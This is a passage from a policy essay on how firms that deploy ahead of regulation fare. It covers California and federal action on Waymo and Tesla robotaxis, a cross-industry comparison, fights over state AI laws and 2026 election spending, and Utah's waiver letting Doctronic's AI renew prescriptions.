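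Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both its driverless-testing and commercial permits. Waymo will therefore have to gather that evidence without running driverless cars on those freeways.

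The DMV treated Waymo much more gently than Cruise, probably in part because it accused Waymo of repeating mistakes but not of hiding them. Waymo's safety record must have helped, and perhaps so did its half a million weekly rides, since many voters would now notice if the service disappeared. The permits also made a narrow response possible, because the DMV could bar Waymo from one kind of road until the company proved that it should be allowed back.

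Federal recalls have been less effective at preventing repeat problems. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but Austin's school district said violations continued after the update. In July 2026 NHTSA's head complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Waymo had issued two more recalls by November 30, one without a fix, according to Carscoops.

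San Francisco has also complained about traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power cut. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city appealed to the federal government because it has no permit it can revoke.

### Tesla removes the driver

Tesla began a robotaxi trial in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. A month later, it started a similar service around San Francisco. It had no California permit to carry passengers without a driver, so there an employee sat in the driver's seat and used the car's driver-assistance system.

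Tesla announced unsupervised rides across the Austin area on June 3, 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Austin officials said Tesla had about 50 cars there and Waymo had more than 250. James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) reports that Tesla said in September its cars had driven more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. At the human crash rate in the insurance institute's study, a million miles would produce about four crashes, so one million miles is too few to show whether Tesla's cars are safer.

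Tesla's robotaxi crashes are also harder for outsiders to check. The institute's method relies on descriptions of each crash. In 2025 Tesla had NHTSA withhold its descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo made its descriptions public.

On September 3, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Waymo's cars had avoided trouble with the federal equipment standards by keeping their ordinary controls. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports Tesla's position that the rules on manual controls do not apply to such a car. The day the rides began, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla had relied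 on treating standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

The agency then sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. One is about a standard that requires brakes to be operated by a foot control. Tesla replied by the October 30 deadline but marked its entire answer confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which petitioned for an exemption for its own vehicle without a steering wheel. In July NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years and to charge for rides, subject to state and local approval. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and the agency can withdraw the exemption.

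The contrast is fair for 2026, but Zoox earlier did much the same thing Tesla is doing now. It certified its own vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency closed the case and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, on condition that it stop claiming to meet the standards. If NHTSA treats Tesla similarly, an awkward settlement is more likely than a ruinous penalty. The maximum fine is about $28,000 per violation, or $28 million for 1,000 cars if NHTSA counts one violation per car. A recall would be worse, because it could require hardware changes, such as adding a brake pedal, that Tesla can't make with a software update.

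NHTSA is also proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive. If it finishes the new rule before the audit, Tesla will have gained a head start with little penalty. But Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). Tesla will need the same officials' cooperation as it adds cars and expands to more cities.

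### Rules from Washington

NHTSA expects to write the first federal safety standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without manual controls (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). Before selling an automated driving system, a manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe (PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*).

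A House subcommittee approved the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. The bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it amid disputes over state powers and safety data (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June, the full committee had still not voted on it.

A separate transport bill includes a federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill with strong support from both parties. But campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon it in mid-November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

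The SELF DRIVE Act would give NHTSA a written case that the software is safe before the cars reach the public, which the agency does not get now. The Act might also end the permit system that let California act against Waymo within a week of the incident on Route 101, depending on how courts read the preemption clause. NHTSA has been examining the Cybercab for three months, and Tesla can keep carrying passengers in it during the examination.

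## What separates the successes from the failures

Tesla and Cruise both faced California's permit rules, but Tesla still sells its software and Cruise no longer exists. No single feature of an industry determines which firms succeed, but the six sets of cases differ enough to test the conditions that Barry and Pollman, Kang and others proposed. In the table, a plus sign means that a condition helped firms that entered early, a minus sign that it hurt them, and a zero that its effect was mixed or varied between firms. The scores are judgements about the United States, made knowing how each case turned out.

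| | Ride-hailing | Short-term rentals | Drones | Finance | Health tests and wearables | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 0 Required, loosely enforced | 0 Restricted, loosely enforced | − Required | 0 Firms disputed which rules applied | 0 Required unless sold for wellness | 0 Required in California, but not for driver assistance |
| Who is punished, and how | + Drivers, with fines the company paid | 0 Hosts at first, platforms later | − Operators, with a fine for each flight | 0 Companies, with fines; managers, with prison for some offences | + Companies, with warning letters first | − Companies, with lost permits |
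| Level of government | + City and state | + Mostly city | − National | − National and state | − National | + Mostly state |
| Users who can be mobilised | + Frequent riders, and drivers | 0 Committed hosts, but few | − Few | 0 Many, seldom decisive | 0 One-time test buyers, daily wearers | 0 Many riders in a few cities |
| Severity and traceability of harm | + Mostly mild, soon noticed | 0 Moderate, hard to measure | − Severe, traceable | 0 Severe, hidden until a collapse | 0 Possibly severe, hard to trace | − Severe, traceable |
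| Who is harmed | 0 Riders, later drivers and other traffic | − Neighbours and tenants | − People in other aircraft or on the ground | + Mostly users | + Users | − Riders and other road users |
| Chokepoints | + Few | 0 Few, until cities used the platforms | 0 Insurers and partners, for deliveries | − Banks and payment companies | + Few for online sales | + Few |
| Popularity of the existing rule | + Unpopular | − Popular with residents | 0 Little known | 0 Varied | 0 Little known | − Matched public caution |
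| Pluses minus minuses | +6 | −1 | −6 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Kept operating? | Yes | Yes, but far smaller in New York | Most had to wait | Some; others went bankrupt | Mostly | Tesla yes, Uber and Cruise no |
| Law changed? | In nearly every state | In some cities, which later tightened it | Yes, in 2016 | For stablecoins, not yet for exchanges | New FDA routes and guidance | Partly |
| On whose terms? | Mostly the companies' | Mostly the cities' | The FAA's | Mixed | The FDA's for 23andMe, largely Whoop's for wearables | Mostly the regulators' |

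The totals separate ride-hailing from drones, but that difference was already obvious. They are much less useful for the four industries in between. Finance scores below health products, but crypto companies won an act of Congress, while 23andMe lost its main product for more than a year. This is partly because the totals give every condition the same weight. They also combine two achievements, getting into a market and keeping what was gained there, which seem to depend on different conditions.

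### Getting in

A rule requiring prior approval is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether deploying first will fail. Uber and Lyft grew even though taxi drivers needed permits. The outcome depended on how much work it took to stop the product, and Uber's 16 self-driving test cars were far easier to stop than its taxi service.

Short-term rentals provide the best evidence on punishment because the company, the cities and the basic restrictions stayed the same and only the target of the rules changed. Most of the other comparisons involve different companies in different industries. Rules aimed at hosts achieved little in San Francisco or New York, while rules aimed at the platforms cut listings steeply.

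The threat of prison deters managers more than the threat of a fine, but only if they think prison is likely. It worked on Uber in France and on Coinbase with money transmission laws, but not on 23andMe, which had little reason to expect prosecution.

Chokepoints fit the pattern well, as with Libra's payment partners and Binance.US's banks. The main counterexample is Theranos, whose partner Walgreens did not stop it. A partner is a chokepoint only if a regulator pressures it or it is careful on its own.

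Larger studies of ride-hailing suggest that entry was easier than the famous disputes imply. Marxist Sociology's *We Break It You Buy It* (2022) describes a study of how the largest American cities responded when Uber arrived illegally. Almost half did nothing. Cities responded more strongly where drivers protested, where the existing law was stronger, or where Uber arrived later. The finding on later arrival supports Barry and Pollman's emphasis on speed, since those cities had had time to watch what happened elsewhere.

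Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, studied 174 American cities that Uber entered between 2011 and 2015. Sixty-two, or 36 percent, banned it soon afterwards. The researchers used the number of terms a mayor had served as a measure of how safe the mayor was from rivals. They controlled for factors including the size of the local taxi industry, unemployment, crime and the order in which Uber entered the cities. At the average, each extra term made a ban about 4 percentage points more likely.

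This is what we would expect if size protects companies from bans by frightening politicians, because a mayor with a safe seat has less to fear. However, the measure of a ban is a little broad, since it includes cities that Uber or Lyft left after calling new rules too onerous. The companies' decisions therefore partly determined which cities counted.

Most of these bans did not last. *Uber Über Regulation* (Tzur, 2019) found that regulators had eventually approved ride-hailing in 77.5 percent of the 40 largest American cities. That is compatible with the 36 percent rate of early bans, which counted only regulators' first response.

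### Keeping the gains

Once a product is established, its success depends more on the people it affects than on the penalties it faces. Uber's riders could vote in the places where they used it, but most of Airbnb's guests were staying somewhere they couldn't vote, and 23andMe's existing customers had nothing to lose from regulation.

Early accounts missed that mobilising users can bring stricter rules along with legalisation. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) compares American states from 2012 to 2019. Where ride-hailing companies had urged users to petition the state government, legalisation was more than four times as likely. But those states also adopted about 75 percent more of the four safety requirements that the companies opposed: higher insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licences and vehicle inspections. Lobbying was also associated with legalisation,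 but the rules that came with it were looser.

One explanation is that users wanted ride-hailing to be both legal and safe. Mobilising users was linked to stricter rules only where they could write their own messages to legislators, which suggests that some of them asked for protections the company had not requested. Another possible explanation is that companies mobilised users mainly in states that were already hostile and would have written strict rules anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilise users, but they make no causal claim. The companies seem to have learned from the experience, since their petitions to states peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists they hired kept rising.

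The popularity of the existing rule is one of the better predictors of success. The two Zenefits disputes are close to an experiment, and Kang's scooter companies and Airbnb in New York also fit the pattern. Kalshi's sports contracts in California are a partial exception, though the courts haven't yet decided whether Kalshi can keep offering them.

Harm to outsiders can make entry easier, as Edelman and Geradin pointed out, but later it creates opponents, such as the tenants and neighbours who turned against Airbnb in New York. Harm to customers seems less dangerous politically when they are scattered and learn of it late. FTX's customers lost access to billions of dollars, yet less than three years later Congress passed the stablecoin law the industry wanted. The conditions that help a company keep its gains are therefore a poor guide to whether the public is better off.

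### Is local law really easier to change?

Barry and Pollman expected firms to do better against local and state law than against national law. Of the eight conditions, this one has the most counterexamples. Crypto companies won nationally, Whoop got the FDA to revise its guidance, and Airbnb lost to city governments.

A better version of the condition is that the firm can find another body with the power to authorize its business, as Uber and Lyft did with state legislatures.

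Few legislatures did the same for Airbnb. *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019) collects every state policy on ride-hailing and short-term rentals from 2009 to 2018. Forty-nine states passed nearly identical ride-hailing laws, more than half of them within 18 months of the first. Only 22 acted on short-term rentals, and they mostly left cities in charge. Party control and other political features of the states did not explain the pattern well. Rosebrook's explanation also has little to do with how popular the companies were. He argues that ride-hailing came to legislators as an insurance question, which states have always regulated, while short-term rentals came to them as a land-use question, which states have always left to cities.

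This complicates the explanation based on where Airbnb's guests vote, but both explanations can be right. Ride-hailing's popularity gave legislators a reason to take it up, insurance gave them a familiar way to do so, and model legislation made the process even faster. Companies that can choose how officials classify their product have some control over who regulates them.

European cities were less exposed to being overruled in this way, and the same two companies did worse there. Drapalova and Wegrich (2024), in *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, coded how 99 cities in 21 countries treated Uber and Airbnb in 2019 and 2022. In 2019, cities had written new rules in about half of the cases. The share of cases in which they were enforcing existing rules rose from 20 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2022. For Uber alone, the share of cities with new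 rules fell from about 50 to 15 percent over the same period.

The direction of the change agrees with what happened in New York, Barcelona and London, but the figures probably exaggerate it, because a rule that was new in 2019 may count as an existing rule three years later. The study also treats any new rule as a sign of the company's power, so a cap on Airbnb rentals counts the same way as a law legalising Uber. Both companies kept operating in most of the cities that enforced their old rules, so they passed the first test of success there but failed the second.

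### Which conditions matter most

A firm's ability to enter a market ahead of regulation seems to depend most on whether a regulator can stop the product by acting against a few identifiable parties, such as the company, its bank or its managers. Once the firm has entered, the most important condition for keeping its gains seems to be that the people who would miss the product outnumber the people it harms in the places where the decision is made. What the existing rule protects is almost as important. The level of government matters mainly because it determines how many chances the firm gets.

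Timing also affects which firms succeed. Barry and Pollman observed that political conditions shift and that a firm facing many states can wait until conditions improve. They saw this as an advantage of local fights, but Coinbase had enough money to wait out a national government too.

These rankings are tentative because six industries are too few to establish the importance of eight conditions, particularly when the conditions occur together. Aviation, for example, combines national law, prior approval, severe harm and few users, so it is impossible to tell from that industry alone which of them kept commercial drones on the ground. Comparisons within one company, such as Zenefits in its two disputes or Airbnb before and after the platform fines, avoid some of this problem, but few such comparisons exist.

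Famous firms are also overrepresented in the evidence. Researchers can study Uber's petitions because Uber survived long enough to send them, but hardly anyone has counted the startups that broke a licensing rule and closed after one letter. Firms that waited for permission are just as hard to find. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that places with a more proactive approach to financial technology attract more investment, which would favour asking first. But places that already have a large technology industry have more reason to write such rules, so the investment may have come before the regulation.

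Finally, the outcomes keep changing after the studies appear. In an article posted in March 2016, Barry and Pollman wrote that Airbnb had changed the law in San Francisco and that Uber had won in New York, "at least for the time being". San Francisco voted to fine rental platforms three months later, and New York capped Uber's cars in 2018. A footnote in the article lists Theranos among the companies that had put politically experienced people in important positions. Theranos, whose board included two former secretaries of state, lost its laboratory certificate in July 2016.

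### How AI companies differ from Uber and Airbnb

Uber had to decide when to enter each city, but the customers of a general-purpose AI model often decide whether to use it for medicine or finance. The same chatbot that drafts a letter will discuss a rash, a pension or an aircraft manual, and the developer doesn't have to advertise it for any of these uses. Where the law depends on what a product is sold for, as it largely does with medical devices, a chatbot that isn't sold for a regulated use is in roughly the position Whoop wanted for its blood-pressure reading. A company that sells an AI system specifically to diagnose patients or fly an aeroplane doesn't get this benefit.

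AI companies also start with a large user base, which Uber took years to build. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Any elected government would find it hard to ban a product with that many users. But a regulator concerned about one use can restrict only that use, as the FDA did with 23andMe's health reports and California did with Waymo's freeway trips. Most users would not notice the loss of a function they seldom need.

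No single American agency regulates AI. A developer may answer to a device regulator for one use, a securities regulator for another and a state attorney general for both. Occhiuto's account of Uber suggests that such confusion helps a company, but financial firms' experience is less encouraging.

Barry and Pollman's ideal firm was a startup with little to lose. The leading AI developers are among the most valuable companies in the world, or belong to them, and they sell to hospitals, banks and airlines that have their own lawyers. They can afford to wait for approval and to pay damages, which makes them attractive to sue. A company with only $50 million to lose has more reason to gamble. This applies to the small firms that build specialised products on the large developers' models, and these firms may well take the greater risks.

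### The fight over state AI laws

State preemption of city rules helped Uber and Lyft more than any petition did, and parts of the AI industry have sought a federal law that would override state AI laws in the same way. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

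The order did not have the intended effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the position of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can override state and local law where Congress has given it the power, as the town of Newton found when it tried to regulate drones. Congress has given no agency that power over AI as a whole.

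A more serious proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Their draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The objection is relevant because preemption loosens regulation only if the rules that replace the state laws are looser. Uber benefited when states preempted city rules because the state laws were less strict.

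A federal law that preempts state rules on AI "development" would probably not affect a state's rules on who may practise medicine or sell insurance, because those rules are not about developing AI. Even if developers won preemption, a hospital using their AI in Ohio could still have to follow Ohio's medical law.

### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

The AI industry borrowed its electoral strategy from crypto. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It resembled Fairshake, the crypto industry's group, which had helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. But AI companies are more divided over what they want than crypto companies were. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports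 candidates who favour AI regulation.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, so the result is weak evidence that voters punished the industry's candidates for their views on AI. It is better evidence that campaign spending has less effect when the other side spends too. Few voters had strong opinions about stablecoins in 2024, but by 2026 many had opinions about AI, which they associated with lost jobs, higher electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

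Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that their bills must get past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hopes this will produce a modest compromise. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible, along with tougher oversight, but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

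Smith's caution is reasonable because Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any federal AI law passed before the end of 2028 will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats can block the broad preemption he wants, and he can veto the strict rules many of them want. The two sides could conceivably trade national safety requirements for limits on state law, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft shows that members of both parties have considered this. The chance that Congress will enact a law overriding most state rules on AI development by the end of 2028 is about 25 percent, though this is a judgement, not a calculation. That estimate would be too low if a bill of this kind cleared a committee in 2027 with substantial support from both parties.

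In the likelier case, companies will work under existing statutes, state law and whatever enforcement discretion agencies choose to exercise. Those differ a great deal between medicine, finance and aviation. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. Can the product reach people without anyone's approval, for example as a general-purpose tool?
2. Can a regulator stop it by acting against a few parties, such as the developer, a hospital, a bank or an insurer, and does anyone risk prison?
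3. If it fails, who is hurt, will they know what caused it, and can they sue?
4. Would enough voters miss this particular use if officials took it away?
5. Does the existing rule mainly protect the public or the businesses already in the market?
6. Does another body have the power to allow the product, and how long will the officials who now favour it stay in office?

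## AI in medicine

A medical AI product faces four barriers in the United States. The FDA may require permission to sell it, state law reserves the practice of medicine for licensed people, courts can hold someone liable for its mistakes, and insurers can refuse to cover its use. A product sold to diagnose or prescribe faces all four, while a general-purpose chatbot avoids most of them.

### The four gates

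Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, as it does for wearables. The FDA judges this mainly from the company's labels and advertisements, though it can also consider the product's design. 23andMe and Whoop both fought the agency over intended use. How customers use the product matters much less. Someone with chest pain may ask a chatbot what is wrong, but the developer sells the chatbot for questions of every kind and states in its terms that it is no substitute for a doctor. If a startup sold the same model as a heart-attack detector, it would need the FDA's permission, even if the answers were identical.

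This distinction is becoming harder to defend. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot where users can connect their medical records. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health, and that the new service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Meanwhile, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the share of leading models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26 percent in 2022 to about 1 percent in 2025. A disclaimer in the terms of use may still protect the company, but few patients will read it.

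In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the FDA's medical device rules. The software must advise health professionals, not patients. It may draw on patient records and medical literature, but it may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart rhythms. The professional must also be able to check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions, saying it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that meets the other conditions but gives only one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate.

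The requirement that doctors can check the reasoning is hard to apply to language models. A model can give reasons and citations, but they may not describe how it reached its answer, and a doctor with fifteen minutes per patient may not read them.

State licensing is the second barrier. Only people can hold a medical licence, and practising without one is often a crime. Deciding how to treat a particular patient usually counts as practising medicine, while giving general information about a disease does not. A doctor can legally consult software because the doctor still makes the decision. Federal law also requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for many drugs. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI qualify as a practitioner if it had state authorisation and FDA approval, but Congress has not passed the bill.

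Under malpractice law, a doctor who follows bad advice from software is generally still responsible for the result, so doctors and their hospitals are cautious about buying it. A chatbot's developer has no patients in the legal sense, so an injured user has to argue that the product was defective or the company was negligent.

Getting insurers to pay is often the slowest step in deploying medical AI. Insurers mostly pay for procedures that have a billing code, and few AI products have one. An exception is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected the damage in 87 percent of those who had it and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker accepted malpractice liability and later obtained a billing code. Even so, Wu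 and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of test in more than five years.

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical journals, did not need anyone to pay for the product because it is free to use and funded by advertising. The company says that more than 40 percent of American doctors use it daily.

| Gate | General chatbot | Adviser to doctors | Product that diagnoses or prescribes alone |
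|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Usually outside the device rules | Exempt if it meets the 2016 conditions | Needs permission, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce |
| State licence | Not needed for general information | The doctor's | Needs a waiver or a change in the law |
| Liability | Developer, if a user can prove a defect or negligence | Mostly the doctor and hospital | Company and any doctor who signs |
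| Payment | Subscriptions or advertising | Hospital budgets or advertising | Patients' fees, or a billing code |

### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Since September 2023, the American health company Doctronic has run a free, anonymous chatbot that answers health questions, a service that requires no medical license. It also wanted its AI to renew prescriptions, which Utah reserves for licensed professionals, so it applied to the state's regulatory sandbox.

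Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that companies can apply whether current law is ambiguous or forbids their product (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

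Utah officials and Doctronic signed the waiver in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division promises not to punish the company for unlicensed practice, and makes a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on renewals for patients they have never dealt with. The waiver lasts twelve months, and patients can still sue.

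Utah allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 drugs in the programme, all for chronic conditions. They include statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and some blood thinners. The state excluded controlled substances, such as opioids.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares this with a national prescription database, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. The AI then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit with a doctor to patients the AI did not clear.

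Doctors' supervision was to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review every renewal afterward. After that, doctors would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for detecting rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 500 renewals, the chance of seeing none would be about 60 percent in the first 250 renewals and 14 percent in the next 1,000. The state has since made the first phase stricter by requiring 250 reviewed renewals in each group of drugs before that group can advance.

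Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the waiver lapses and the licensing division can enforce the ordinary rules. This gives the state much more control than California had over Uber in 2012, because Doctronic's service depends on a document that one official can cancel.

### The medical board's objection

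The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members recommended in a signed letter that the service be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or the patient may have a new side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without a doctor's check may spend years on the wrong treatment.

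The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

The reply was reasonable about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later ones, when the AI would act before any doctor checked its decisions. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, made the same point in a letter to the board. It added that high agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself prove that the AI is safe to use alone.

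Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state proposed several changes that critics had wanted. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) objected to Doctronic's terms of use, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. For a patient paying $4 per renewal, the limit would have been $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the limit. It also wanted to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and add checks for several other drugs.

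The memo is less convincing on medical records. Doctronic's prescription database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results or a specialist's notes. The office admitted that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their records, partly because the riskiest drugs were already off the list. The office wrote in the memo that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it also proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list, namely the blood thinners and the blood-pressure pill chlorthalidone.

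A strict requirement would also have drawbacks. The memo cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and these people may benefit most from easy renewals. It also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Going without blood-pressure pills for a month because no appointment is available can be more dangerous than renewing the prescription without a recent blood test.

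The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it gained influence over the terms. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state removed flecainide and a headache drug and now consults a working group of board members on new proposals. Companies must also have malpractice cover for AI-related harm, through insurance or their own funds.

### Results from Utah

About three months after the launch, the office said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them until later phases.

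The five-month results covered cases that Doctronic's own doctors had reviewed. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They also thought 31 percent of the cases the AI referred to them had not needed a doctor.

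The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. If so, the 91 percent agreement rate may be near the highest anyone could expect. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewing doctors often wanted facts that the AI had not collected, whereas two doctors with the same facts may still disagree over a judgement.

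Utah has set a higher standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines under a waiver similar to Doctronic's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early result would not have met that standard. Its original agreement listed how often doctors agreed with its AI as a benchmark but set no required rate.

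### The FDA stands aside

Utah's waiver covers only state law. An AI that decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug looks very much like a medical device under federal law, and if no doctor reviews its decisions first, it is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption for software that advises doctors. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

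Doctronic therefore asked the state for permission but relies on federal enforcement discretion. A later FDA could take a different view, and a promise from Utah would be no defence. The state partly deals with the federal prescription rule by requiring a licensed doctor's name on every renewal, but a court might not accept this if the doctor had never seen the request.

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's AI will go further and write first prescriptions for acne after examining photographs of the patient's face.

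Nolla's AI may choose only creams and other skin treatments, and it must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and children to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, and that the AI will then prescribe for 500 patients while a doctor reviews its decisions daily. The state's own description of the first stage instead requires two doctors to approve each prescription. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the publication that the pilot leaves open whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA review.

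Acne is a sensible place to start using medical AI because mistakes are usually mild and patients can see whether the treatment works. Ride-hailing was easier to accept than surgery for the same reasons. However, success with acne would be weak evidence of how well AI can treat heart disease.

Utah has also begun to involve established hospitals. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report the results. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators. Hospitals could become allies of AI companies, as they did of laboratories that ran their own tests. They could also persuade the state to favour AI that works under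 their doctors over AI that competes with them.

The presentation to the medical board mentioned about 40 further proposals. It also outlined a possible permanent licence for AI, in which an FDA evaluation would replace medical school and a period of state monitoring would replace a residency.

### The FDA's discussion paper

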